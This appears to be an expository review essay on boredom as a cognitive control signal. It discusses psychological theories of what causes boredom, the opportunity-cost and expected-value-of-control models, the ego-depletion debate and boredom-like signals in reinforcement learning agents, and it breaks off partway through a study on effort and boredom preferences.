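# Boredom as a cognitive control signal and what it implies for artificial agents

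## What is boredom, and what would make it a control signal?

Boredom is the unpleasant condition of wanting to engage the mind and failing to. Philosophers and novelists have written about it for centuries, but most psychologists paid it little attention until recent decades. Many researchers who study it now think it is useful because it signals that the current activity is a poor use of a limited mind and makes a change of activity more likely. Some machine learning researchers have used this idea to build programs with a comparable internal quantity. How far the comparison holds depends on what we mean by "boredom" and "signal".

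A woman is proofreading the six hundred references in a long book, checking the initials, year and italics in each. By the hundredth, she has read the same line three times, looked at the clock and begun to wonder what is in the fridge. She is good at the work, she slept well and nobody is hindering her, but she wants something to occupy her mind, which the list doesn't do.

Psychologists use nearly the same task to bore people in the laboratory. Feng, Liu and Zhong (2022), in *People Cheat on Task Performance When They Feel Bored*, had 104 students copy out either ten references or two. The first group rated their boredom at 4.96 on a seven-point scale, and the second at 3.49. van Hooft and van Hooff (2018), in *The state of boredom*, gave 120 people either a long or a short version of a set of chores that included copying references and counting the letters in them. Boredom was 3.61 on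 a five-point scale for the long version and 2.48 for the short one. The long version took about 53 minutes and the short one 34, so sessions like these increase both tedium and time on task.

*The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues, 2012) defines boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity," a definition that much of the later literature repeats. In its account, a bored person cannot focus attention on the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity would need, is aware of this failure, and attributes it to the environment. The proofreader, for example, notices her attention drifting from the list and blames the list for it.

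This is state boredom, an episode with a beginning and an end. Boredom proneness is a lasting tendency to be bored often and in many situations. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022), in *Same Same but Different*, report that the two correlate only moderately. People who score high on proneness do not necessarily get bored sooner when an experimenter gives them something dull to do. This is partly because the usual questionnaire asks people whether they sit around with nothing to do, so it measures how they cope with boredom as well as how easily they get bored. Danckert, Mugon and colleagues (2018), in *Boredom*, treat proneness as a chronic habit of responding badly to the state. They suspect that acquaintances who say they are never bored do get bored, but find something to do as soon as it sets in. Evidence that boredom-prone people gamble more, for example, is therefore weak evidence about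 the effects of an episode of boredom.

### Boredom and its neighbours

Fatigue is the easiest state to confuse with boredom, because long dull work produces both. Rest relieves fatigue but not boredom, and a bored proofreader sent to lie down in a dark room will probably feel worse. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) build a theory on this difference in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*. They propose that fatigue reflects the value of pausing so the brain can process past experience, and that boredom reflects the value of seeking out something new to learn. Each state can also worsen the other. Wolff and colleagues point out that a tired person feels able to do fewer things, which leaves fewer that might interest her.

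Apathy lacks boredom's desire for something to do. An apathetic proofreader would leave the list alone and not mind, whereas Danckert and colleagues describe the bored person as restless and "aggressively dissatisfied".

Frustration comes from a blocked goal, as when the file with the references will not open. Boredom and frustration can move in opposite directions. Wolff and colleagues cite a study in which making a game harder raised players' frustration and lowered their boredom. But boredom can turn into frustration when people cannot escape it. In the experiment by van Hooft and van Hooff, bored participants who had to do the chores in a fixed order, under curt instructions, rated their frustration at about 36 out of 100, compared with about 26 for those who could choose the order. Choice made no reliable difference among participants given the short version.

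Flow is complete absorption in an activity, with time passing quickly. Wolff and colleagues advise against calling it the opposite of boredom, since there are many ways of not being bored. Someone resting contentedly on a bench, for example, is neither bored nor in flow.

Curiosity is harder to separate from boredom, because bored and curious people both look for information. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, imagine a patient in a waiting room who leafs through a magazine after seeing an intriguing headline. Watching him won't tell us whether he is bored or curious. They compare boredom to hunger, which nearly any food satisfies, and curiosity to appetite, which is for something in particular. Boredom arises when a situation provides little information, and almost any richer source relieves it, whereas curiosity arises from a specific gap in what a person knows and is relieved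 only by the missing information.

A proofreader who checks the news, then looks out the window, then goes to the fridge is bored. If she instead notices that the author of a 1921 article died in 1910 according to another entry, and tries to find out how that happened, she is curious, and she is not bored while she investigates. Seiler and Dan argue that a person cannot be bored and curious at the same moment, though they base this on how differently the two states feel rather than on an experiment. As lasting traits, the same person can have both, and studies have found correlations between them from about −0.3 to about +0.5.

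### What the word "signal" commits one to

Cognitive control is the set of processes that direct attention and effort towards a chosen task and away from competing ones. In *Cognitive Control*, Badre (2024) identifies it by a person's ability to respond to the same thing in different ways as her goals require. When proofreading a reference list, for example, she can check whether an interesting title is in italics instead of reading it for its meaning. Badre adds that control works in a feedback loop. People track their errors, the effort they are spending and the reward they are getting, and adjust their control in response. Calling boredom a control signal means counting it as part of this feedback.

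A mind needs a control signal mainly because it can do few things at once, so whatever it does has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. If the best other use of the proofreader's hour is the index, then spending it on the references means giving up an hour's progress on the index. The walk she might also have taken does not add to the cost, since she could not have done both in that hour. One family of theories treats boredom as a measure of this cost. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) objects that feelings of effort and fatigue also rise with opportunity cost, and neither of them is boredom.

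The proofreader also does not know what most of her alternatives are worth. She can exploit, which means continuing with the option she currently believes is best, or explore, which means trying others to learn their value. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant, where the familiar one is safe but a new one may be better. Exploring usually means giving up something now for a possible gain later. An agent can stay with a mediocre choice for good if it never explores, but it gets no benefit from what it has found if it never stops exploring.

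A control signal must meet two conditions. Some quantity in the agent must track something about the activity, such as how much reward it yields or how much is left to learn from it, and that quantity must change what the agent does next. A fuel gauge behind a sealed panel meets only the first condition, because it tracks the fuel level but doesn't affect the driving. A coin toss that decides whether a proofreader stops meets only the second, because the result doesn't depend on the work. A thermostat meets both. If boredom is a control signal, its level, *b*, rises when the activity yields too little, and the probability of carrying on falls as *b* rises, other things being equal.

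People often override boredom. Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, class boredom with hunger, pain and fatigue as states that prompt a kind of behaviour but can be resisted. They argue that the feeling of effort is the feeling of resisting such states. A bored proofreader who makes herself finish the list is therefore no counterexample to the theory that boredom is a control signal. It would count against the theory if bored proofreaders were no more likely to stop or let their attention drift than interested ones under the same pressure to finish.

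Danckert and colleagues compare boredom to pain. Pain is useful because it prompts a response, such as dropping the hammer that hit your thumb and fetching some ice. The comparison holds only up to a point, because pain usually has a location, which narrows down the response, whereas boredom, on their account, indicates only that a change is needed. The proofreader could respond by writing a small program to check the italics, picking a quarrel with a colleague or going home. This makes the theory harder to test than it looks. Since any change of behaviour would fit the theory, an experimenter has to show that bored people change their behaviour more, or sooner, than others.

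Two claims are often made alongside the claim that boredom is a control signal, but do not follow from it. The first is that boredom evolved to drive exploration, as Wolff and colleagues hold. A quantity could steer behaviour without having evolved for that purpose. The second is that acting on boredom is wise. A signal can be misleading, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm.

### Signal and feeling

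The two conditions don't mention experience, and definitions of boredom differ on whether a person must be aware of it. Eastwood and colleagues define boredom as an aversive state in which the person is focused on being unable to engage, which rules out boredom that goes unnoticed. Wolff and colleagues start from boredom's function and allow that it may act before the person is aware of it. Their example is an academic who finishes a paragraph and, for no apparent reason, switches to social media. They suggest that the unpleasant feeling begins when small escapes of this kind fail to help.

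There is little evidence on whether the feeling of boredom itself causes the change in behaviour. In the first study by Feng and colleagues, students who had copied ten references claimed to have solved an average of 1.47 out of two unsolvable word puzzles, against 1.05 for those who had copied two. The students who had done more copying therefore cheated more, but reported boredom barely correlated with cheating (0.07). The researchers suspect that asking students about their boredom altered it. The dull task may also have affected behaviour through something other than the feeling students reported. In the second study, with 139 students and a fuller questionnaire, reported boredom did correlate with cheating, though weakly (0.20).

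The function of boredom is easier to separate from the feeling in artificial agents. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) gives a formal account of boredom in a program that seeks information. Agents with boredom consistently learned a model of their world better than other curious agents did. This result does not depend on whether the program felt anything. A boredom-like signal is an internal quantity that lowers an agent's tendency to continue an activity that yields too little reward or information, whether or not the agent feels anything. Showing that a machine has such a signal does not establish whether it is ever bored in the sense that Eastwood and colleagues define.

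### Tasks, instrumental goals and final goals

An agent is any person or machine that takes in its situation and chooses actions. Much of the mathematics of boredom comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Agrawal and colleagues write *R*(*s*) for the reward an agent receives in state *s*. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy yields a large total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less.

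In this vocabulary, a boredom-like signal makes an agent less likely to choose actions that continue its current activity. A designer can do this by making dull states less rewarding, or by changing how the agent picks its actions without changing the reward.

A bored agent's current task is distinct from the goals behind it, and this matters for describing what changes when the agent changes course. Badre observes that people typically want the states of the world that their actions bring about, not the actions themselves, and a task like making coffee breaks down into subgoals such as measuring the grounds. Most tasks therefore have a reason behind them, and often that reason has a further reason. Suppose the proofreader checks references to earn a living by proofreading, and wants the living for the sake of her daughter's welfare. Checking the list is her current task. Earning a living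 by proofreading is an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it serves something else. Her daughter's welfare is a final goal, which she pursues for its own sake.

A bored proofreader who works to support her daughter might put the references aside and work on the index until lunch, which changes only her task. After some years of reference lists, she might give up proofreading and open a bakery, which changes an instrumental goal. She can still judge both changes by her daughter's welfare. The bakery, for example, is a good idea if it supports the two of them at least as well. Her final goal would change only if she stopped valuing her daughter's welfare for its own sake and valued something else instead. She could not justify that change by her daughter's welfare, and it is not obvious how boredom with reference lists would cause it.

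Psychologists who write about boredom seldom need this distinction, and they may use "goal" in any of the three senses. When Danckert and colleagues write that a bored person has to find and pursue a new goal, their examples are tasks on the scale of finishing a tax return. Evidence that bored people take up new tasks does not show that they acquire new final goals. People also want more than one thing for its own sake, and an occupied mind may be one of those things. If so, a proofreader who leaves a dull trade even though she will earn less is acting on a final goal she already had.

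## What makes a person bored?

If boredom is a control signal, it rises when an activity yields too little of something, but this leaves open what that something is. Danckert and Elpidorou raise a similar objection to theories that define boredom by its function. They argue that calling boredom a signal to do something else doesn't explain what makes a given episode boring or how the feeling leads to action.

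Psychologists explain boredom in several ways, and four cases help to tell the explanations apart. A factory worker screws caps onto shampoo bottles all day. A student sits through a lecture in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. A night nurse watches the heart monitors of six sleeping patients, and nothing happens. A man waits in a bare room for someone to call his name. Any of them could be bored, although the student has too much to take in, the man has almost nothing to take in, and the nurse's work is very important.

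### Failures of attention

*The Unengaged Mind* attributes boredom to a failure to engage attention, whether with one's surroundings or with one's own thoughts. Earlier theories traced boredom to the effort of concentrating on a task, but Tam, van Tilburg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attention Drifting in and out* that people also get bored when they have no task. For example, a man in a waiting room has nothing to concentrate on, but he could plan a holiday in his head. According to *The Unengaged Mind*, he is bored if he can't get absorbed in that either.

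Lapses of attention may cause boredom as well as result from it. Andrew Hunter and John Eastwood studied this in an experiment that York University summarises in *Boredom and Attention* (2018). Half of a group of undergraduates watched a boring video and half an interesting one. All of them then did three blocks of a task in which they pressed the space bar whenever a number appeared, unless it was a 3. Danckert and Elpidorou report that students' boredom at the start did not predict their errors early in the task, but those who made more errors in the first block were more bored after it. This suggests that the lapses came first. In later blocks, students who were more bored beforehand also made more errors, so the influence may run both ways once boredom has set in. But these are only correlations, and a student who was losing interest for some other reason might have made more errors and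 felt more bored without either causing the other.

Eastwood and colleagues' definition also requires a bored person to be focused on her failure to engage. In *Self-Focused but Lacking Self-Knowledge*, Bambrah, Moynihan and Eastwood (2023) tested the related idea that focusing on oneself causes boredom. They had 112 people write for nine minutes, either about what made them different from others or about things like the features of a gas station. Writing about themselves did not make people more bored. In a second experiment, 119 people watched five minutes of either a sitcom or a man talking in a monotone about his job at an office supply company. The dull video increased people's attention to their own thoughts and feelings. Self-focus therefore looks more like an effect of boredom than a cause. These results don't refute the definition, which requires a person to notice only that she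 is failing to engage.

Danckert and Elpidorou point out that military drone operators report boredom even though their job requires sustained attention. Bored operators may make more mistakes, but they are clearly still attending to something. Danckert and Elpidorou conclude that boredom depends on whether attention is *adequately* engaged, and that purely attentional theories don't specify what would be adequate.

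### Lack of meaning as a separate cause

*Boring thoughts and bored minds* (Westgate and Wilson, 2018) proposes that either of two mismatches is enough to cause boredom. The first is between an activity's demands and a person's available mental resources, whether the activity demands too much or too little. The second is between the activity and the goals the person values. A tired commuter playing a simple game on her phone stays attentive and enjoys it because the game demands little and she has few mental resources to spare. If she were rested, she might find the same game boring.

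Their largest body of evidence comes from 14 studies, in which 1,364 people rated how bored they were during various activities, how hard they found it to concentrate, and how meaningful the activity felt. Trouble concentrating and lack of meaning each predicted boredom, and their effects added up, so people who reported both were the most bored. If either cause is enough on its own, then, it is enough for some boredom but not for the most a person can feel, because the other cause can still add to it. Each person also gave all three ratings at about the same time, so some people may have rated an activity as meaningless because it bored them.

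Experiments avoid this problem. Westgate and Wilson made a mundane task more or less meaningful by offering or withholding a donation to charity, and people were more bored without the donation. They also gave people a ten-minute simulation of air traffic control. Those who found it too easy or too hard were more bored than those who found it about right, whereas frustration rose with difficulty. *Why Boredom is Interesting*, Westgate's 2018 dissertation on the model, reports that both too little and too much stimulation can make attention fail, causing boredom. It also reports that the type of boredom affects whether people next prefer something interesting or something enjoyable. This partly explains how boredom leads to action. A person with capacity to spare should look for something interesting, and one who is overwhelmed should look for something easy.

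The hardest case for Westgate and Wilson's model is a person wholly absorbed in something she considers worthless. The model allows that she can be bored, which sounds odd. Someone who has spent two hours on a silly phone game may regret it afterwards, but it isn't clear that she was bored while playing. Tam and colleagues object that studies consistently find failures of attention in boredom, and that lack of meaning and lack of attention usually occur together. They concede that this shows only what boredom is typically like. They also object that, in the model, people with low engagement in a meaningful task are not bored. But by low engagement Westgate and Wilson mean a state like the tired commuter's, who can pay attention because the task requires little of it.

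### The gap between wanted and actual engagement

Tam and colleagues think a lack of meaning causes boredom by weakening attention. They describe boredom as a loop, and one of their examples is a teacher who has to grade assignments and then prepare her next class.

Suppose a teacher is grading her thirtieth essay about the same poem. The work is repetitive and seems pointless, so she doesn't much intend to focus on it, and it is late, so she has little attention to give. Her actual engagement, *A*, falls. Tam and colleagues suggest measuring *A* by adding a second task, such as responding to a tone. If grading occupies her, doing both at once should slow her down or cause mistakes. She also has a desired level of engagement, *D*, which depends on the situation. Doodling may be engaging enough in a meeting she cannot leave, but not at home with a shelf of films. She gets bored when the gap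 *D* − *A* is large enough to notice.

Her attention then shifts, perhaps to her phone, to a daydream, or back to the essay, which she may return to because she reminds herself of the deadline. If what she turns to engages her enough, the boredom fades until her engagement next drops. Otherwise the gap remains and the loop starts again.

Tam and colleagues suggest that going through the loop repeatedly has lasting effects. If the phone relieves her boredom, she learns to reach for it, and eventually a small drop in engagement makes her reach for it before she is bored. If she keeps forcing her attention back to the essays, they expect her to have less self-control when she moves on to preparing the class. They derive both hypotheses from research on conditioning and self-control.

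The best evidence that *D* matters comes from an experiment in which people sat in a room with only their thoughts for entertainment. The room was empty for one group, while the other group's room held things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that they were not allowed to touch. The second group was more bored. Both groups were allowed to do the same thing, and Tam and colleagues argue that the objects raised people's desired level of engagement. However, the objects also raised the opportunity cost of sitting still, so the result fits that theory equally well. Danckert and Elpidorou propose a more direct test, in which experimenters change people's expectations before giving them the task.

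It is difficult to use the loop to predict what a bored person will do. Tam and colleagues accept that where attention will go is hard to know beforehand, because it depends on personal preferences, what the situation allows and how much the person values finishing the task.

In Danckert and Elpidorou's own theory, boredom also depends on how actual engagement compares with desired engagement, but engagement includes more than attention. It also includes being willing to make an effort and acting to get meaning or information in pursuit of a goal. People have an optimal zone of engagement, and boredom is one signal that they have left it. To detect this, a person needs a desired level of engagement, a way to monitor the current level, and a way to compare the two. Reading a detective novel on the beach can keep a person in her zone if she wants to relax, but not if she wants to finish a draft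 for a colleague. A climber on a route beyond her ability may also be in her zone if she wanted that much of a challenge.

They argue that this explains cases that a need for novelty does not. A lecture in an unfamiliar language can be boring even though it is full of novelty, and a regular family meal may be meaningful without being new.

### A set point, and why some people are bored so often

In *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of a zone by comparing it to how the body regulates temperature. A body that gets too cold shivers to warm up. Similarly, a person whose engagement leaves its optimal range feels bored and looks for something else to do. Effort and anxiety can also signal a departure from the range. Relaxation belongs near the lower edge of the range, since a relaxed person is doing little and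 doesn't want to do more.

In support, Trudel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won every round or lost every round. Those who felt they had either a great deal of control or very little were the most bored. They acknowledge that this experiment, like the one on air traffic control, measures engagement only indirectly.

Allostatic accounts of boredom add anticipation to the earlier theories. Homeostasis is a reaction to a change that has already happened, such as shivering in the cold. Allostasis is regulation by prediction, and its target can move. For example, a traveller who remembers being bored on a long train journey packs a book for the next one.

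Trudel and colleagues use this to explain why some people are prone to boredom. Someone's internal model of what he needs, or of how rewarding things will be, may be faulty. For example, he might expect a thrilling party and find it merely pleasant. He gets bored, decides he needs something more exciting, and raises his standard, so fewer parties will satisfy him. Or his acceptable range might be so narrow that only a few activities fall within it. Trudel and colleagues also allow that he may simply be bad at monitoring how engaged he is.

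The evidence for this is suggestive. Boredom-prone people tend to seek stronger sensations, as they would if their bar were high, but so might people who are often bored for other reasons. In a third study, Bambrah and colleagues found that boredom-prone people pay more attention to their inner experiences but understand them less well, which fits a faulty model of one's own needs. Each tendency was related to proneness even after allowing for the other. But *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trait Boredom as a Lack of Agency* (Gorelik, 2024) offers a rival explanation, that the underlying problem is a lack of agency. Low general ability is unlikely to be the cause, because Gorelik (2019) found only a weak association between proneness and cognitive ability. Boredom-prone people were worse at sustaining attention but better at inhibiting responses.

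An intervention could test Trudel and colleagues' theory more directly. If unrealistic expectations make people prone to boredom, then lowering those expectations should make them bored less often. Trudel and colleagues list this as an open question.

### The accounts applied to the four cases

All of these accounts imply that the factory worker will probably be bored, but they disagree about which changes would help. Suppose he is alert, has asked for an easy shift, and thinks the work is worthwhile. On Westgate and Wilson's model, he should still be bored, because the bottle caps demand much less attention than he can give. On Danckert and Elpidorou's, he may be content, because he is getting the level of engagement he wanted.

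Under Eastwood and colleagues' definition, the student in the lecture is bored only if she attributes her state to her environment. If she thinks the lecture is fine and blames her own preparation, then strictly speaking she isn't bored. On Westgate and Wilson's model, the mismatch between the lecture and her abilities is enough. *Boredom: A Control-Value Theory Approach* (Pekrun and Goetz, 2024) counts too little control over a task as a cause of boredom, as well as too much control and too little value.

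Researchers also disagree about when she becomes bored. Trudel and colleagues suggest she feels effort while trying to make progress, and boredom once she fails and disengages. Under Westgate and Wilson's model, she could be bored while still trying. Asking students every few minutes how hard they were trying and how bored they were would help settle this. Trudel and colleagues leave open whether boredom works the same way at the upper and lower limits of the range.

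The nurse's work has plenty of meaning, so on Westgate and Wilson's model she is bored only because it demands too little. Reminding her that lives depend on it should make her less bored even if her attention doesn't improve. On Tam and colleagues' model, the reminder should help only if it brings her attention closer to the level she wants. They cite a study in which students sat through an uninteresting 20-minute lesson, and those given a reason to put in effort were more engaged. This shows that meaning can improve engagement, but it doesn't rule out that meaning also affects boredom in other ways.

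The man in the waiting room has too little to do, and waiting there serves no goal of his except getting his turn. Tam and colleagues cite a study that sampled people's experiences during daily life and found that doing nothing in particular was among the most boring activities. People were most often bored in airports and medical facilities. Yet some people are happy to sit and do nothing. *Time in suspense*, a study of boredom in a virtual waiting room, notes that how people experience waiting depends on the length of the wait, their schedule and their state of mind. Theories that include a desired level of engagement explain this easily, because a man who wants a rest has no gap between the engagement he wants and the engagement he has. Westgate and Wilson would have to say that resting is one of his goals, or that he is so tired that even an empty room demands enough of him.

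### Disagreements about causes and about description

Some of these disagreements are about causes, and experimenters could settle them by changing one factor while holding the other fixed. They could test whether pointlessness can bore people whose attention is fully engaged, or bores people only by weakening their attention. They could also test whether an easy task bores an alert worker who wanted an easy day.

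Other differences are mostly about level of description. Westgate and Wilson describe two causes of boredom, while Danckert and Elpidorou describe a comparison between actual and desired engagement. Both accounts can be right, just as the heating can come on both because somebody opened a window and because the temperature fell below the thermostat's setting. Danckert and Elpidorou accept that meaning, attention, novelty and opportunity cost all matter, because each affects the comparison. Eastwood, van Tilburg, Danckert and Elpidorou between them helped to write three of the earlier accounts, and all four co-wrote the 2025 set-point paper, which also suggests that the accounts are compatible.

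One objection to functional theories is that calling boredom "a signal to do something else" doesn't explain what makes an episode boring. A defender can reply that a definition of boredom need not list its causes, just as we can say what pain is for without listing everything that hurts. This is fair, but the causes still need explaining. Westgate and Wilson propose two. Tam and colleagues, and Danckert and Elpidorou, propose a mechanism in which a gap between actual and desired engagement makes a person look for something that would close it.

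The mechanism is hard to prove wrong. Desired engagement varies between people and from moment to moment, so a theorist can explain any episode of boredom afterwards by saying that the person must have wanted more engagement. The explanation is informative only if researchers can measure or change the desired level before the person gets bored. Trudel and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know which measurements would show where a person's optimal range begins and ends. Until they do, Westgate and Wilson's model is easier to test, because an experimenter can vary a task's difficulty and its meaning separately and see whether boredom changes as predicted.

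## How does boredom help decide where effort goes?

A proofreader who is bored with a list of references can make herself carry on, but it takes effort, and she can't keep it up all day. Self-control is the use of cognitive control to resist impulses and distractions. For about two decades, most research on it explained this limit with the "strength model", which Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced in 1998. According to this model, self-control draws on a limited resource, perhaps glucose. Someone who has just used a lot of this resource is in a state the group named ego depletion, and does worse at the next task that needs it. On this view, the proofreader stops because she has too little of the resource left, and boredom has little to do with it.

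### Why the limited resource lost support

In the standard experiment, people do two tasks in a row. One group might copy a text but leave out every letter *e*, which requires repeatedly overriding a habit, while a control group copies the whole text. Both groups then try to solve anagrams that, unknown to them, have no solution. If using self-control depletes it, the first group should give up sooner. A 2010 meta-analysis of the published experiments estimated the average effect of depletion at 0.62 standard deviations, which is moderately large.

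Experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, however, so published results may overstate the effect. One sign of this is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Carter and McCullough found that pattern in the depletion studies and tried to correct for it in a 2013 commentary. One method gave an effect of 0.25, and another gave −0.10, which was not reliably different from zero. Even if 0.25 is right, an experimenter would need more than 460 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, rather than the 84 implied by the original estimate. About two dozen laboratories later ran the same depletion experiment on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect.

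Wolff and Martarelli (2020), in *Bored into depletion?*, mention other findings that fit badly with the idea that self-control uses up a limited resource. Incentives can cancel the apparent depletion. People also feel more tired the longer they do the Stroop task, in which they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, but their performance does not necessarily get worse.

Performance does get worse in some tasks. Timme, Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking Self-Control*, showed students 600 letters in ten minutes and had them press the space bar for every X but hold back for every Y, which was one letter in five. Wrong presses rose by about 8% with each block of 100 letters, while errors stayed level in a comparison task that had a separate key for each letter. How energetic the students felt changed in a similar way in both tasks and did not correlate reliably with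 their errors. They may have been running out of some resource, or pressing the bar may have become a stronger habit. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) proposes that the processing units that do effortful work weaken with use. So the two-task experiments no longer give much reason to believe that self-control draws on a general resource, though some narrower kind of weakening with use remains possible.

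### Effort as the price of doing one thing at a time

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, explain the same facts without assuming a mental fuel that runs out. Some mental processes, such as holding numbers in memory or suppressing a habit, can serve only one or a few tasks at a time. While the proofreader uses them to check dates, she can't use them to plan her daughter's birthday, so checking dates has an opportunity cost. Kurzban and colleagues suppose that the brain estimates the value of other uses for these processes and compares it with the value of the present task. She feels the result as effort, boredom or fatigue, which leads her to give the list less attention, and she starts to miss mistakes.

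Nothing has run out in this story. A meeting room can hold only one meeting at a time, but meetings don't use it up.

Suppose that checking references is worth 5 units a minute to her in total, including pay and satisfaction, and that the best other use of her mind is worth 6. She loses 1 unit for every minute she stays, so she should feel some pull to leave. Now her client offers a bonus worth 2 units a minute. Checking references is now worth 7, which is 1 more than the alternative, so the feeling should ease even though she hasn't rested or eaten. If a resource had run out, the bonus might make her wish she could continue, but it wouldn't restore the resource.

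The example also shows that the feeling cannot depend on opportunity cost alone, because that cost is 6 both before and after the bonus. For the bonus to help, the feeling has to depend on the value of the alternative minus the value of the task. The bonus changes that difference from 1 to −1.

This test is not decisive, because a resource can be low without being empty. If a bonus restores a proofreader's accuracy, she had not run out of self-control, but she may have been saving what little she had left until someone paid her enough to use it. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, note that opportunity costs should affect the feeling of effort whether cognitive control is limited by finite processing capacity, a metabolic resource that runs down, or interference from noise.

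In another 2013 commentary, Cohen and Saling ask why anyone should feel such a pull while already doing the best thing available. A supporter who thinks one candidate is the best has no reason to campaign partly for a rival just because the rival has improved. She should switch only when the rival becomes the better candidate. The objection is a good one for people who know what their options are worth, but the proofreader is guessing. If she puts the list at 7 and the index at 6, she could easily have the order wrong, so a mild restlessness that makes her look up and check might be worth having.

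Daydreaming is important to the model because it is an alternative that is always available. *Feeling the force* (2018), a study of mental effort during a simulated workday, argues that daydreaming is immediately rewarding and that people can do it during an easy task but not a hard one. Hard tasks therefore have higher opportunity costs, and people should find them more unpleasant.

That helps to explain why hard work is tiring, but it makes the boredom of dull, easy work harder to explain. A factory worker who screws on bottle caps can daydream all day, so the job has little opportunity cost for his mind, yet he may be very bored. The model better explains boredom during dull tasks that demand constant attention, such as watching a monitor for a rare signal, because they block daydreaming and offer almost no reward.

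### The expected value of control

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published a more general theory in the same year, *The expected value of control*. It concerns two choices, which task to control and how intensely. A person picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability, minus the cost of the control:

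EVC(*c*, *s*) = Σ P(*o* | *c*, *s*) × V(*o*) − Cost(*c*)

Here *c* is a particular kind and amount of control, *s* is the situation, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. V(*o*) includes what the outcome leads to later as well as its immediate reward.

Suppose finding the mistakes on a page is worth 10 to the proofreader, and missing them is worth nothing. If she reads closely, she has a 90% chance of finding them and the effort subtracts 3, so close reading is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. If she skims, she has a 50% chance and the effort subtracts 1, so skimming is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and she should read closely.

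Boredom could change this calculation in several ways. It might lower the value of the outcome. If finding the mistakes now seems worth only 4, close reading is worth 0.6 and skimming is worth 1, so she skims. Boredom might instead raise the cost, since she has to resist it as well as check the dates. If that adds 3 to the cost of close reading and nothing to the cost of skimming, which lets her mind wander, close reading falls to 3 and skimming stays at 4, so she still skims. Or boredom might make other rewards look larger. If the index was worth 5 and now seems worth 7, she leaves the list and works on the index.

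An observer who sees her skimming the list can't tell whether boredom has made the job seem less valuable or made it take more effort. One test would be to offer her an easier version of the same job and a harder but different one. If effort is the problem, the easier version should appeal to her. If the list has lost its value, an easier list won't help much, and she may well prefer the harder job.

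Wolff and Martarelli expect the second result. They think the feeling of effort mainly reflects the cost side of the calculation and makes people avoid further effort, while boredom mainly reflects the benefit side and makes people change what they are doing. Kurzban and colleagues' model instead traces both feelings to the same comparison. One reason to separate them is that a proofreader who has given up and is gazing out of the window may be thoroughly bored while making no effort. That is easy to explain if effort is the feeling of resisting boredom and similar states, as Holton and Holton argue, but harder to explain if both feelings measure the cost of carrying on.

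The division isn't absolute, because Wolff and Martarelli also accept that boredom makes staying on a task more effortful. When an activity loses value, it justifies less effort, but continuing it takes more effort because other activities become more appealing.

### Boredom in the depletion experiments

Wolff and Martarelli use this idea to explain some of the confusion over ego depletion. Experimenters give the control group a very easy task so that it uses as little self-control as possible, but very easy tasks are often boring. For example, depletion researchers use copying out text as an undemanding control task, while boredom researchers use it to bore people. Bored participants have to use self-control to keep their attention on the page. They are also more inclined to look for something else to do, which leaves them poorly prepared for the next task, such as solving anagrams.

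This could hide an effect. Suppose, for example, that leaving out the letter *e* takes 4 units of self-control and resisting boredom while doing so takes 1, whereas ordinary copying takes 1 and resisting boredom takes 3. The experimenter believes the groups differ by 3 units, but the totals are 5 and 4, so they differ by only 1.

Direct evidence is limited. Wolff and Martarelli counted more than 600 studies of ego depletion but knew of only one that had tested whether the less demanding task was more boring. That study found that an ordinary Stroop task bored people more than a harder version that made them keep switching between tasks. In another study, people who only watched numbers appear on a screen reported increased effort and fatigue. Veronika Job and colleagues found that under one condition people did better after a hard task than after an easy one. They suspected that the easy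 task had bored the participants, but did not test this.

Boredom could also exaggerate the depletion effect instead of hiding it, if the hard task is the more boring of the two, perhaps because it seems pointless. A theorist who looks only at the results could therefore use boredom to explain a large effect, no effect or a reversal. To address this, Wolff and Martarelli propose measuring boredom repeatedly during both tasks. They also suggest that an easy first task should harm the later performance of people who are prone to boredom and make little difference to people who are not. If they are right, many of the experiments were poor tests of the strength model, including those that seemed to support it, but this would not revive the model.

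### When people avoid effort and when they avoid boredom

If effort and boredom are both unpleasant, people should avoid whichever is worse in a given situation. Experiments by Wu and colleagues in 2023 gave some support to this. People preferred an easy memory task to a hard one, preferred the hard task to doing nothing, and had no preference between the easy task and doing nothing. These preferences don't form a consistent ranking, perhaps because each participant chose between only two of the options.

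Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024), in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, gave every participant all three pairings. In two of the tasks, four digits appeared one after another, and the participant typed the answers after adding 1 to each digit in one task or 3 in the other. For 3, 7, 1, 9, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 0 when adding 1, and 6, 0, 4, 2 when adding 3. In the third task, the words "do nothing" stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Each person made 60 choices, 20 for each pairing. The choices did not affect their reward or the length of the session.

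The researchers ran the experiment twice with students from the same university. They analysed data from 49 students who took part online, on their own computers, and 51 who came to the laboratory, handed over their phones and sat alone in a room containing only a computer.

Both groups were more likely to choose adding 3 when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was adding 1. The odds differed by a factor of about 2 online and about 1.3 in the laboratory. If people simply preferred less effort, the pattern would be the opposite, since doing nothing is the easiest option.

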